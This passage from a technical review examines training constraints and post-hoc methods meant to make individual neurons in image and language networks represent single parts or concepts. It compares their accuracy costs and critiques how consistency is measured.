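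People also named the parts the filters had learned for each animal. For cats, about 90 per cent of the filters responded to eyes, noses, mouths or ears. This supports the researchers' claim that the networks usually encode heads, which they regard as the most distinctive part. For horses, however, 75 per cent of the filters responded to the torso.

This crowding is possible because no term in the loss compares one filter with another. Many filters can therefore represent the same part, although *FICNN* (2023), a survey of methods for interpreting convolutional networks, claims that minimising the loss guarantees a distinct part for each filter. Such a layer can still meet the goal of one region per neuron, but if most of its filters represent torsos, it represents a horse incompletely.

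### Limits of the design

A single peak suits heads and noses but not grass, fur or sky. Even for parts, the mask has the same size and diamond shape everywhere, so it cuts off the ends of a long leg and can include other things around an eye. The 2019 paper lists textures among the method's limitations and recommends the method only for late layers, since early layers mostly represent textures. The method also assumes that each picture contains one object. If a picture contains two cats, a filter that consistently detects heads would have two peaks, and the loss would penalise it as if it had mixed a head with a leg.

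The method assigns filters to categories and assumes that categories don't share parts. Its inter-category term would therefore penalise a filter that detects the eyes of both dogs and cats, even though that filter has one meaning. The number of filters needed also grows with the number of categories. A VGG-16 layer with 512 filters has about 85 per category for six animal categories, but only about one for every two categories when there are 1,000.

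The researchers also left out residual networks, a serious gap because these were already widely used. Their skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so a single map can contain patterns from several filters, and a loss on the map no longer acts on just one of them. In later tests on Pascal VOC Part, the Interpretable CNN version of ResNet-18 reached 93.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.8 per cent for the ordinary network. This drop was larger than in any of the four original networks.

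The 2019 paper also tested how much a picture had to change before the network misclassified it. The Interpretable CNNs needed changes that were 4 to 20 per cent smaller on average, but these differences were smaller than the variation between pictures.

### Grouping filters that respond alike

The results for residual networks come from *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021). Its method drops the templates and masks so that a filter can represent a region of any shape, such as sky. It divides the filters in a layer into *K* groups and trains the filters in each group to respond to the same region.

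The similarity of two filters is *s*ᵢⱼ = *ρ*ᵢⱼ + 1, where *ρ*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between their activation maps over all training pictures. It ranges from 0 for opposite maps to 2 for maps that rise and fall together. For groups *A*₁ to *A*ₖ, the loss is

Loss = −Σₖ (Σ *s*ᵢⱼ for *i*, *j* in *A*ₖ) / (Σ *s*ᵢⱼ for *i* in *A*ₖ and *j* in the whole layer).

If four filters form two equal groups and all have identical maps, each fraction is 8/16 and the loss is −1. If the maps match within each group but are uncorrelated between groups, each fraction is 8/12 and the loss is −1.33. The loss reaches its minimum of −2 when the maps match within each group and are opposite between groups. The loss therefore depends on differences between groups, which the Interpretable CNN does not use.

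Training alternates between two steps. The first keeps the network's weights fixed and regroups the filters to minimise the loss, a known problem called spectral clustering for which an algorithm already exists. The second updates the weights for one pass through the pictures, with the groups fixed. In multi-category tasks, an extra loss term encourages each group to respond to only a few categories.

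This loss does not prevent a filter from mixing parts. If every filter in a group is active on both the head and the leg of a cat, their activations match perfectly, and the loss is low as long as the other groups respond to something else. Shen and colleagues argue that agreement within a group makes each filter's meaning stable, but a stable meaning can still combine several parts. The Interpretable CNN at least penalises a filter for having two separate peaks.

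To measure a filter's inconsistency, they calculated the share of its active area on each labelled part and took the entropy of those shares. A filter active only on heads scores 0, and one split equally between heads and torsos scores 0.69 with natural logarithms. This is a better test of mixing than the part-interpretability score, because activity on a second part always raises the entropy. They also measured diversity, the share of pixels covered by the active areas of at least a fifth of the filters. Lowering the activation threshold increases diversity but usually makes filters less consistent, so they compared networks at equal diversity.

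Compositional CNNs were more consistent than both ordinary and Interpretable CNNs in these comparisons, including on residual networks. Filters in ordinary CNNs were hardly more consistent than a baseline made by shuffling activation maps between images.

But the measures favour the new method in some respects. The whole background counts as one concept, so a filter active on sky, grass and branches gets a score of 0, meaning it is perfectly consistent. In multi-category tests, each whole animal is one concept, so the cat filter for heads and legs would also score 0. The diversity measure counts a region only if at least a fifth of the filters cover it. The tests on animals and birds used five groups, so if the groups are equal in size, one group is just enough. A layer in which every filter represented a different small region would have a diversity of zero, although it would meet the goal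 of one region per neuron very well.

The cost in accuracy was lower than for the Interpretable CNN in most tests.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary | Interpretable CNN | Compositional CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, one Pascal animal | 98.66% | 95.39% | 97.12% |
| ResNet-18, one Pascal animal | 97.77% | 93.30% | 96.90% |
| DenseNet-121, one Pascal animal | 98.29% | 96.55% | 97.52% |
| DenseNet-121, birds | 99.92% | 99.22% | 98.83% |
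| VGG-16, all six Pascal animals | 89.71% | 91.60% | 87.51% |

The VGG-16 comparison may not be entirely fair. The Interpretable CNN figures are identical to those from 2017, so they probably come from the earlier experiments. Shen and colleagues, however, added batch normalisation, which stabilises training, to their own VGG networks.

### Later successors

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *PICNN*, retested the compositional method on ResNet-18. Accuracy rose from 95.2 to 95.5 per cent on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, but fell from 78.2 to 75.4 per cent on Pascal animals and from 89.5 to 87.1 per cent on STL-10. They also measured how informative each filter's activation is about the category. Compositional filters were less informative than ordinary ones on all three datasets, scoring 0.067 against 0.191 on CIFAR-10. These scores show poor class selectivity, but they aren't evidence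 that the filters are mixed.

PICNN assigns filters to categories instead of parts. It learns a probability for each pairing of a filter and a category, then trains the network to classify pictures correctly using only the filters drawn for the predicted category. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 94.8 per cent accuracy with those filters alone and 95.1 per cent with all of them. The method also worked on a vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into patches and passes information between them. But accuracy fell from 61.9 to 55.5 per cent on a dataset with 200 categories, which suggests that tying filters to categories hurts accuracy when there are many categories. Guo and colleagues give up the aim of one region per filter, because a filter for cats may respond to any part of a cat.

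Other methods learn object parts without tying them to individual filters. *PDiscoNet* (2023) learns a few part maps, such as four or eight, from category labels alone, and *PDiscoFormer* (2024) does the same with vision transformers. Earlier methods of this kind used a loss that made each part small and compact. PDiscoFormer replaces that loss with one that favours connected areas of any shape, much as the compositional method replaced the diamond-shaped templates.

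A clean map of a part doesn't guarantee that the features under it describe only that part. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict properties such as a bird's head markings from a network's values at one part. With DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, the values at the wing predicted properties of the head almost as well as the values at the head did. Some of this could reflect real correlations between the parts of a bird, so the researchers compared the results with a network that processes each part separately from the start. That network showed substantially less leakage between parts.

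They did not test the Interpretable CNN, but it also applies its masks late, after earlier layers have combined information from a wide area. A filter that peaks on a cat's head could therefore still depend on the legs. Hiding everything except the head and measuring the activation again would show how much the filter depends on the rest of the image.

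## Other training constraints: class gates, labelled bottlenecks and competition

The Interpretable CNN's loss constrains the shape of a filter's activation map. Other methods constrain which classes a filter may be used for, which label it has to match, or how many neurons may be active at once. Most of them reduce accuracy by only a few points, but a neuron can satisfy several of these constraints and still respond to a mixture of regions.

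### Gates that tie filters to classes

*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) adds a gate after the last convolutional layer. The gate is a matrix *G* with a row for each class, a column for each filter and entries between 0 and 1. When a training picture shows a cat, the network multiplies each filter's map by that filter's entry in the "cat" row. An entry of 0 blocks the filter, and an entry of 1 leaves its map unchanged.

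Ideally, each column would contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so that each filter served one class. The researchers relax this because similar classes share features. They require only that the largest entry in each column be 1, and they penalise the matrix when its entries add up to more than a limit *g*:

Loss = CE(*y*, *ŷ*) + *λ*₁ CE(*y*, *ŷ*ᴳ) + *λ*₂ *d*(‖*G*‖₁, *g*).

CE is the usual classification loss, *ŷ* is the prediction without the gate, and *ŷ*ᴳ is the prediction with it. The penalty *d* is zero until the sum of the entries, ‖*G*‖₁, exceeds *g*.

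The gate blocks most filters, so the training signal that passes through it is much weaker than the ordinary one. To keep the ordinary signal from dominating, Liang and colleagues alternate between gated and ordinary epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training pictures). In a gated epoch, they update both the network's weights and the gate, then rescale each column of the gate so that its largest entry is 1 again. In an ordinary epoch, they remove the gate and update only the weights. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, one epoch in three was gated. The network runs without the gate at test time, since choosing a row would require knowing the class.

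On CIFAR-10, the gated network was 91.9 per cent accurate and an ordinary one 91.7 per cent. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the gated network was 67.8 per cent accurate and the ordinary one 69.8 per cent, so the researchers' claim that the method doesn't sacrifice accuracy fails there. One possible reason is a shortage of filters. The average entry in the ImageNet gate was 0.0016, so the entries for 512 filters and 1,000 classes add up to about 820. At least 150 classes therefore had no filter that was fully open to them.

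The filters became more selective. Liang and colleagues measured the mutual information between a filter's average activation and the class it is most informative about. On CIFAR-10, this rose from 0.112 to 0.160, or from about a third to about half of the maximum, which is 0.325 for one of ten equally common classes (using natural logarithms). The network also depended on the filters that the gate assigned to planes, and it stopped recognising planes when the researchers removed them. An ordinary network still recognised planes after losing the tenth of its filters most active on them.

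The gate produces class-selective filters with a demonstrated effect on the answer, but it doesn't restrict each filter to a single region. It multiplies the whole map by one number, so it treats a map with two bright spots the same as a map with one. The cat filter that fires on heads and legs could have a gate entry of 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and no term in the loss would penalise it. A localisation test by Liang and colleagues also doesn't check for a single region. In a ResNet-152, the average IoU between a single filter's map and the cats in the pictures rose from 0.38 to 0.47. Because the target is the whole animal, a filter that covers the head and legs would score higher than one that covers only the head.

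The gate lets classes share filters for common parts more readily than the Interpretable CNN does. For example, a wheel filter can keep high entries for both cars and trucks. In 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, each class typically had about 6 of the 64 filters to itself, and classes shared the remaining 4 or so.

### Channels with names, and channels that compete for each position

Losch and colleagues instead decide what each channel should represent before training it. They insert a narrow layer, called a semantic bottleneck, into PSPNet, which assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. The supervised version has 70 channels. Eleven represent materials, such as brick and glass, and the other 59 represent objects, such as the road, or parts of cars, people and other objects.

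Cityscapes, the street-scene dataset, has labels for classes but not for parts or materials. The researchers therefore train the channels on Broden+, a later collection of labelled pictures, and keep the rest of the network fixed. Each channel is a simple classifier that reads the original layer at one position. They then insert the channels into the network and retrain only the layers after them on street scenes, so this retraining can't change the concepts the channels detect.

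On labelled parts of street scenes, the AUiC, the score based on each channel's best mean IoU, rose from under 0.1 to over 0.3 at both tested layers. An AUiC of 0.3 means an average best mean IoU of 0.65. For a small part, that corresponds to an ordinary IoU of about 0.3, far above Network Dissection's threshold but well short of a clean outline. The evidence is thin because this test set has only 11 coarsely labelled pictures covering 38 concepts. On whole classes such as "road" and "car", the supervised channels didn't consistently beat ordinary ones.

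Of the constraints in this section, labelled bottlenecks target semantic consistency most directly, and they fix the set of concepts in advance. But they don't guarantee that the rest of the network uses each channel only for its named concept. A channel for car wheels still outputs a continuous value at every position, and later layers could use small variations in that value for something else.

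The unsupervised version needs no part labels. At each position, a softmax turns the channels' values into shares that add up to 1, and a temperature controls how unequal the shares are. If two channels have values of 1.0 and 0.8, their shares at a temperature of 1 are 55 and 45 per cent. At 0.1 they are 88 and 12 per cent, and at 0.01 the first channel's share is almost 100 per cent. Losch and colleagues lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 during training. In the finished network, the strongest channel at each position outputs 1 and the others output 0.

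At the middle layer, 25 such channels replaced 1,024 ordinary ones, and the AUiC on the street-scene classes rose from 0.05 to over 0.4. At the last layer tested, 36 channels replaced 4,096. Losch and colleagues report that both kinds of bottleneck recover the original network's segmentation accuracy, though their paper shows this in plots without listing the figures.

Having one winner per position doesn't give each winner one meaning. With 25 channels, the middle layer can pass on only one of 25 codes for each position, and these have to cover everything visible in a street. The channels followed the task's 19 classes, which preserves most of the information the later layers need. A channel for cars then covers wheels, windows and doors, so whether it has one meaning depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. Two rare things could also share a channel without hurting performance if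 the task never requires the network to distinguish them.

### Rarer activity and single meanings

*DISCOVER* (Panousis and Chatzis, 2023) makes neurons compete in small blocks. Each unit in a block computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and a softmax converts the sums into probabilities of winning. The network draws one winner using these probabilities, passes on its sum and sets the other units to zero. If two units have sums of 2 and 1, the first wins 73 per cent of the time. The draw is random even after training, so the same picture can activate different units on different runs.

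The block size fixes the share of units that are active. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for two sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, and ResNet-18 accuracy on Places365, a dataset of scene images.

| Units per block | Share active | DeiT-Tiny | DeiT-Small | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | varies | 72.2% | 77.0% | 52.25% |
| 2 | 50% | 72.5% | 77.3% | 53.9% |
| 4 | 25% | – | – | 51.0% |
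| 8 | 12.5% | 71.7% | – | 49.5% |
| 12 | 8.3% | – | 77.0% | – |
| 16 | 6.2% | 71.1% | 76.7% | – |
| 24 | 4.1% | 70.5% | – | – |

The transformers lose less than two points when only about 4 per cent of the units in a competing layer are active. The ResNet-18 loses nearly three points when 12.5 per cent are active.

Sparse activity makes a network's response to a single picture easier to examine. With 16-way competition, the last block of DeiT-Tiny has 48 active units, whereas in the ordinary network about 98 per cent of the block's 768 units have non-zero outputs. This contrast is somewhat inflated because the count treats units as active even when their output is at the activation function's minimum. For the picture that Panousis and Chatzis discuss, the weakest units listed for the ordinary network all output that minimum, −0.17.

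A unit that is rarely active can still have more than one meaning. The head-and-door neuron fired on 180 of 1,000 photographs, half of them heads. If it fired on only 18, nine heads and nine doors, it would be active a tenth as often but just as ambiguous. In a block of 16 units that win equally often, each unit is active on about 6 per cent of pictures, enough to cover 62 whole ImageNet classes. A block also always has a winner, so a unit can be active on a picture merely because the others in its block respond even less. The training loss in *DISCOVER* also discourages clear-cut specialisation, because it includes a penalty that grows as the chances of winning within a block become less equal.

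The measured gains in labelling are small. With 20,000 common words as possible labels, the similarity between the units' labels and the class names rose from 0.613 to 0.646 in DeiT-Tiny with 16-way competition. On a second test, the average share of classification-layer neurons given the correct label rose from 78.0 to 78.3 per cent. Neither test measures whether a unit also responds to something else. For a picture that activates units labelled "white fur under tail" and "white plumage", the second most active unit in the eight-way network is labelled "a cucumber plant", so either that label is wrong or the unit responds to more than one thing.

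Evidence from other networks is mixed. Mixture-of-experts language models send each piece of text to only a few of their many groups of neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that neurons in these models are significantly less polysemantic than those in ordinary models. The paper describes this as an association with sparse routing, and some of the difference could arise because each group receives a narrower range of text, which gives its neurons fewer unrelated things to respond to.

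Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that very small networks could become more monosemantic without a higher loss if training settled on a different solution. The more monosemantic solutions had moderately negative biases, which keep a neuron silent until its input is strong enough, so in these networks rarer activity accompanied single meanings. However, *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) reports monosemantic neurons in a module trained on top of a vision-language model without any sparsity constraint. Its neurons respond to concrete objects in early layers and to properties of the surroundings in deeper ones. If that result holds up, sparsity is neither sufficient nor necessary for single meanings.

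### Orderly maps and grouped neurons

Some constraints make a network's activity more orderly in space, which can look like progress towards single-region neurons. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) adds a fixed rule modelled on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their eight neighbours are alive. The rule averages the activity of the eight positions around each unit in the layer's input. It switches an inactive unit on when about five eighths of the neighbourhood is active, and keeps an active unit on when about three eighths is. Training changes only the weights around the rule.

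Cohen and Gilmore call this lateral inhibition and report that it moves saliency maps from the background onto the object. It also makes the networks more accurate on noisy pictures but less accurate on clean ones. But a saliency map shows which pixels affect the whole network's answer, not what any one neuron responds to. The map could lie entirely on the animal even if every neuron responded to a mixture of heads, legs and tails.

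The activation maps also become smoother, which is more relevant here, but smoothness is little guide to what a unit represents. The researchers compared ten versions of the rule on handwritten digits. One version filled most of the map with a uniform value but scored 0.95 for smoothness, compared with 0.94 for the version they chose. The chosen rule preserves the digit's shape through all ten layers. Each unit in that network has a fixed position on the grid, so a unit that follows the shape would be active for every digit with a stroke at that position.

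Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested how a spatial constraint affects individual neurons. They arranged the neurons of a vision transformer on a grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbours. Their monosemanticity score is 1 for a neuron active on only one class and 0 for a neuron equally active on all 100 classes in the dataset. The score was 0.234 without the constraint and 0.236 with it, a difference well within chance. Both values correspond to activity spread evenly over about 34 classes. Accuracy fell from 61.2 to 59.6 per cent with the constraint.

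The constraint did change how groups of neurons behave. Ranka and colleagues took the 16 neurons most active on a class and copied their activations from a picture of that class into the network's processing of another picture. This changed the class score 1.7 times as much as copying 16 random neurons did in the ordinary network, and 2.8 times as much in the network trained with the constraint. They conclude that scores for single neurons miss a real gain in groups. However, their score measures only class selectivity, and they concede that classes may be too coarse to detect neurons for textures and parts, so it remains unclear whether semantic consistency improved.

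Tests with people give a better argument for spatial constraints. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) collected more than 15,000 responses on where the features of six vision transformers fire and what they represent. Features with more local activations were easier to interpret, and the paper recommends training for locality. This correlation, from six models, does not yet show that adding such a constraint would help.

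### Rewarding consistency directly

The methods so far hope that consistent neurons will follow from some other constraint. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, put consistency itself into the loss. They start from a score introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which asks how similar the pictures that activate a neuron are to one another. A fixed image model, such as CLIP, turns each picture *n* into a vector *h*ₙ of length 1. If *a*ₙ is the neuron's activation on that picture, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

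MS = Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ(*h*ₙ · *h*ₘ) / Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ, summed over all pairs of pictures *n* < *m*.

A pair of pictures counts heavily only if the neuron is strongly active on both. Suppose a neuron is equally active on 100 pictures of heads and 100 of car doors, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.3 between them. Its score is about 0.55, compared with 0.8 for a neuron active on heads alone. Weaker activations also count, so the score covers more of a neuron's range than the ten pictures that activate it most.

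Comparing every pair is too slow for training. The researchers avoid it by adding up the weighted vectors once, because the squared length of that sum already contains every pairwise product twice, plus each picture's product with itself. The numerator is therefore

½(‖Σ *a*ₙ*h*ₙ‖² − Σ *a*ₙ²),

and the denominator simplifies in the same way. For 65,536 pictures, the calculation takes 1.2 seconds instead of 25 minutes and gives exactly the same score. MonoLoss is 1 minus the average score of the active neurons in each batch of training pictures, and training adds it to the ordinary loss with an adjustable weight.

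Most of the experiments use sparse autoencoders, which re-express a trained network's activity using new units, only a few of which are active at once. The table shows results for one type of autoencoder on Open Images photographs. The last column is the share of the variation in the original activity that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Network supplying the activity | Average score: without / with MonoLoss | Variation reproduced: without / with |
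|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.361 / 0.514 | 78.6% / 78.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.445 / 0.554 | 75.9% / 75.6% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 0.137 / 0.424 | 67.8% / 64.5% |

MonoLoss raised the score in 23 of 24 comparisons across four types of autoencoder, three networks and two datasets. A rise was expected, because the loss rewards a higher score. A more independent check is class purity, the share of the pictures activating a unit that belong to the unit's most common class. It rose for every combination of network and autoencoder, in the best case from 0.152 to 0.723. In one example, a unit trained without MonoLoss activated most strongly on pictures of polar bears and ice, but also activated weakly on pictures of sports and food. With MonoLoss, the same unit responded mostly to bears at every activation strength.

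Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also used the loss to fine-tune a ResNet-50 and a CLIP model directly, which is closer to the goal of single-region neurons in the network itself. They report that the images activating each neuron became more consistent and that ImageNet accuracy rose by up to 0.6 per cent. Most other constraints reduce accuracy, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls the wider question of whether monosemanticity helps performance unsettled.

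The loss compares whole pictures, not the areas where a neuron is active. A neuron that fires on a cat's head in some pictures and on its tail in others could score as well as one that fires only on heads, because every picture shows a cat. The method therefore makes the subject of a neuron's pictures consistent, but to make the region consistent too, it would have to compare crops around the active area, as SemanticLens does when it describes a neuron.

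### Fewer connections in language models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrain the connections between neurons. They train language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons. The researchers also keep three quarters of the activations at zero.

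To test the result, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do it when everything else was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depends on it.

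The circuit for quotation marks includes one neuron that detects either kind of mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The second neuron has a clear meaning, but an observer who looked only at its highest activations would miss its response to single marks. When Gao and colleagues checked such units on the full range of training text, some but not all were exactly monosemantic. A unit can therefore appear to have one meaning within a task and still respond to other things elsewhere.

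Sparse weights help most with interpreting connections between mixed neurons. If two neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 pairings of meanings. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough to examine one by one. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

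This approach has much greater drawbacks than any of the image methods. Gao and colleagues say their models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and will probably never match the most capable systems. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Even a network designed for interpretability can still have polysemantic neurons. *MonoQPM* starts from QPM, an image classifier built so that people can follow how its final features lead to each class. Clustering the activity of those features showed that some were polysemantic, and separating their meanings made the classifier's predictions more efficient without retraining it.

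## Splitting mixed neurons after training

*MonoQPM* separates the meanings of mixed neurons in a classifier designed to be interpretable. Other methods are meant to do the same in ordinary networks, also without further training. Most of them use the previous layer. If a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, one set of neurons in that layer may activate it for dogs and another for cars. Researchers could then split the neuron by separating these two sets of inputs.

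Suppose a neuron has four inputs and a bias of −1. Two inputs come from neurons for fur and muzzles, with weights 2 and 1. The other two come from neurons for doors and wheels, also with weights 2 and 1. On a photograph of a dog, the fur neuron outputs 2, the muzzle neuron outputs 1 and the others output 0, so the total is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 1 = 4. If a car activates the door and wheel neurons just as strongly, the total is 4 again. But the contributions, which are each input multiplied by its weight, are (4, 1, 0, 0) for the dog and (0, 0, 4, 1) for the car, so they distinguish the two.

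Two subunits can therefore replace the neuron. The dog subunit keeps the weights for fur and muzzles, the car subunit keeps those for doors and wheels, and each takes half the bias.

| Photograph | Old neuron | Dog subunit | Car subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | 4 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Dog and car | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The subunits add up to the old value in every row. They have to be added before the ReLU, because applying ReLU to each subunit first would turn the −0.5 into 0 and raise the total for the dog from 4 to 4.5.

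### Sorting a neuron's strongest images

The first of these methods doesn't use the neuron's inputs. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) examined Mixed 7b, a late layer of the image classifier Inception V3. For each neuron they studied, they took the 100 ImageNet pictures that activated it most and described each picture by the average activation of each of the layer's 2,048 neurons. A clustering algorithm then merged similar pictures into groups until the remaining groups were further apart than a chosen threshold. After a second round of clustering, they dropped outliers and any group with fewer than five pictures. They then averaged each remaining group and rescaled the result to length 1. This gave a concept vector, which is a direction across the whole layer.

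Neuron 35 responded to apples, to sports scenes and, in three pictures, to net-like patterns. The net-like group was too small to keep, so the neuron received two concept vectors, based on 52 of its 100 pictures. Another neuron responded to peacocks and vans, and a third to toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog. Most of the neurons that O'Mahony and colleagues analysed in this layer showed some mixing.

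The researchers also tested the vectors on eight people, three of them experts. In each of four questions, participants saw several pictures that matched one concept vector and one that matched another, and had to pick the odd one out. They answered every question correctly. They also agreed with the researchers' proposed labels for four sets of pictures 97 per cent of the time. The test is small, but it is good evidence that the pictures lying furthest along each vector belong together. It doesn't show that the vectors account for the neuron, since they don't add up to its activation and the method had discarded nearly half of the pictures that activated the neuron most strongly.

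Describing a picture by the whole layer's activity also includes information unrelated to the neuron. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron for vegetation on the horizon. Its pictures produce different activity in the layer because some contain aeroplanes and others boats. PURE avoids this by clustering the pictures by how much each neuron in the layer below contributes to the one neuron. It calculates each contribution by multiplying the lower neuron's activation by the derivative of the upper neuron with respect to it. For the neuron in the worked example, the derivative is the weight, so the result is the list of contributions above. PURE does this for the 100 pictures that activate the neuron most strongly, then divides them into a fixed number of groups, normally two, with *k*-means clustering.

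Each group stands for a "virtual" neuron. PURE leaves the network unchanged and assigns each new picture to the group whose average contributions are closest. Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the second-to-last layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. It separated printed letters from orcas in one neuron, and badgers from ketchup and mustard on hot dogs in another.

To measure whether each group had a single meaning, the researchers cropped each picture to the part that mattered for the neuron and calculated the distances between the crops in CLIP's space. In a good grouping, crops are close to others in their group and far from those in other groups. PURE did better on all three networks than clustering by the layer's activations. It came close to clustering the crops with DINOv2, a separate vision model that served as the ideal. The study used no human judges, and CLIP's distances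 were sometimes a doubtful measure of meaning. For example, one neuron seemed to respond to triangular shapes, found in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separated the windmills from the dogs, although the neuron may have a single meaning.

The two studies suggest different rates of mixing. When Dreyer and colleagues divided the neurons' pictures in two, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50 became much more coherent, and they conclude that most neurons in the networks they studied have roughly one meaning. The studies used different networks and also different criteria, since O'Mahony and colleagues counted any separation that appeared at their threshold.

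### Dividing the weights

A virtual neuron is only a way of sorting pictures, so nobody can switch it off or generate an image that activates it. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) builds the division into the network instead. The method first finds a channel that matters to at least two ImageNet classes. For each class, it averages the contributions of the previous layer's channels over the training pictures. If the averages for two classes have a cosine similarity below 0.5, it treats the channel as mixed. Two breeds of dog would usually count as one concept, because they activate the channel through similar inputs.

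The method then makes two copies of the mixed channel, one for each class, and deletes from each copy the weights that mainly serve the other class. Both copies still contain the inputs that belong to neither class in particular, so adding the copies together would count those inputs twice. To correct this, the network subtracts a third, residual channel that contains only those inputs.

In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, channel 1660 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47. After the split, one new channel responded to clocks almost as the old one did and barely responded to cauliflowers, while the other did the reverse. The table gives the averages over all the mixed channels in that layer, as a percentage of the old channel's activation.

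| Pictures from | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The separation is clear, although the rows add up to 105 and 104 per cent, rather than the 100 per cent expected if the new channels recovered the old activation exactly. Hesse and colleagues judged the result by these activations and by generated images, but did not test it with people. The image for the clock channel still contained faint cauliflower patterns.

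Because the method compares classes, it can't detect a mixture within one class. The cat filter that fires on heads and legs would be a candidate for splitting only if it also mattered to another class.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for class labels and allows more than two meanings per neuron. For each neuron, DUNE collects the image positions that activate it most strongly and calculates the contributions at each one, rescaled to length 1 so that only their proportions matter. It then clusters these contributions with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups, determines their number and leaves out ambiguous points. Each group becomes a subunit, and DUNE averages the group's contributions to determine which inputs the subunit should get.

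An input goes entirely to one subunit if its average contribution there is clearly larger than in the others. The margin *ρ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much larger it must be. Suppose an input's average contribution is 0.5 in one group and 0.4 in another. With *ρ* = 0.9, the higher value shrinks to 0.45, which is still above 0.4, so the first subunit gets the whole weight. With *ρ* = 0.7, it shrinks to 0.35, and the two subunits get half each. When there are more than two subunits, several of them can also share an input. DUNE tries 20 values of *ρ* for every neuron and keeps the one that makes each subunit respond most selectively to its own group.

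The fractions of each weight add up to the original weight, and DUNE divides the bias in the same way, so the subunits' values add up to the original neuron's value on every input. But shared inputs leak, meaning that they affect both subunits even when only one meaning is present. For example, the dog-and-car neuron could have a fifth input from a neuron for dark round shapes, which responds equally to dogs' noses and car tyres. If this input has a weight of 2 and an output of 1, the dog photograph gives a total of 6. Each subunit gets half of the new weight, so the dog subunit has a value of 5.5 and the car subunit 0.5, although there is no car. With a weight of 8, the values are 8.5 and 3.5. If both meanings used all the inputs equally, the result would be two half-strength copies of the original neuron. The method of Hesse and colleagues leaks more, because both copies keep the full weight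 of a shared input and the residual channel only corrects the sum.

### How well DUNE's subunits hold together

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on the last layer of DINOv2-B, which has 768 neurons, with an average of eight subunits per neuron. They measured singleness in three ways. The first measure, coherence, is the average similarity, in the network's own representation, of the 100 pictures that activate a unit most. The second is the correlation, over all test pictures, between a unit's real activation and the activation predicted by the single concept that best explains it. For the third, three AI models that can read images compared the nine pictures that most activated each of two units and voted on which set was more coherent.

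| Units | Coherence | Correlation with one concept | Comparisons won | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 0.10 | 42.8% | 84.3% |
| Random division of the weights | 35.7 | 0.13 | – | unchanged |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 0.34 | 66.9% | 84.3% |
| Best sparse autoencoder by coherence | 56.9 | 0.32 | 57.0% | 82.9% |
| Semi-NMF, a matrix factorisation | 51.2 | 0.26 | 78.1% | 78.3% |

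Random division also produces eight times as many units, but they are hardly better than the original neurons, so DUNE's gain comes from how it groups the inputs. However, a correlation of 0.34 means that the best single concept accounts for only roughly 12 per cent of the variation in a subunit's activation. The subunits are much purer than the original neurons, but still far from having a single meaning in the strict sense.

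Coherence is also easy to raise without improving the explanation. When the researchers clustered the network's representation directly and used the cluster centres as units, coherence reached 80.1, but the correlation with one concept was only 0.26. Coherence was high partly because the measure uses the same representation.

The gain varies between networks. In a vision transformer trained on labelled pictures, DUNE won 79 per cent of the AI models' comparisons, more than any other method. In ConvNeXtV2, the only convolutional network in the study, coherence rose from 9.9 to 32.7, but the correlation barely changed, from 0.182 to 0.185. Researchers have mostly pursued the goal of one region per neuron in convolutional networks, so the last result is important here, even though it appears only as a single row in an appendix.

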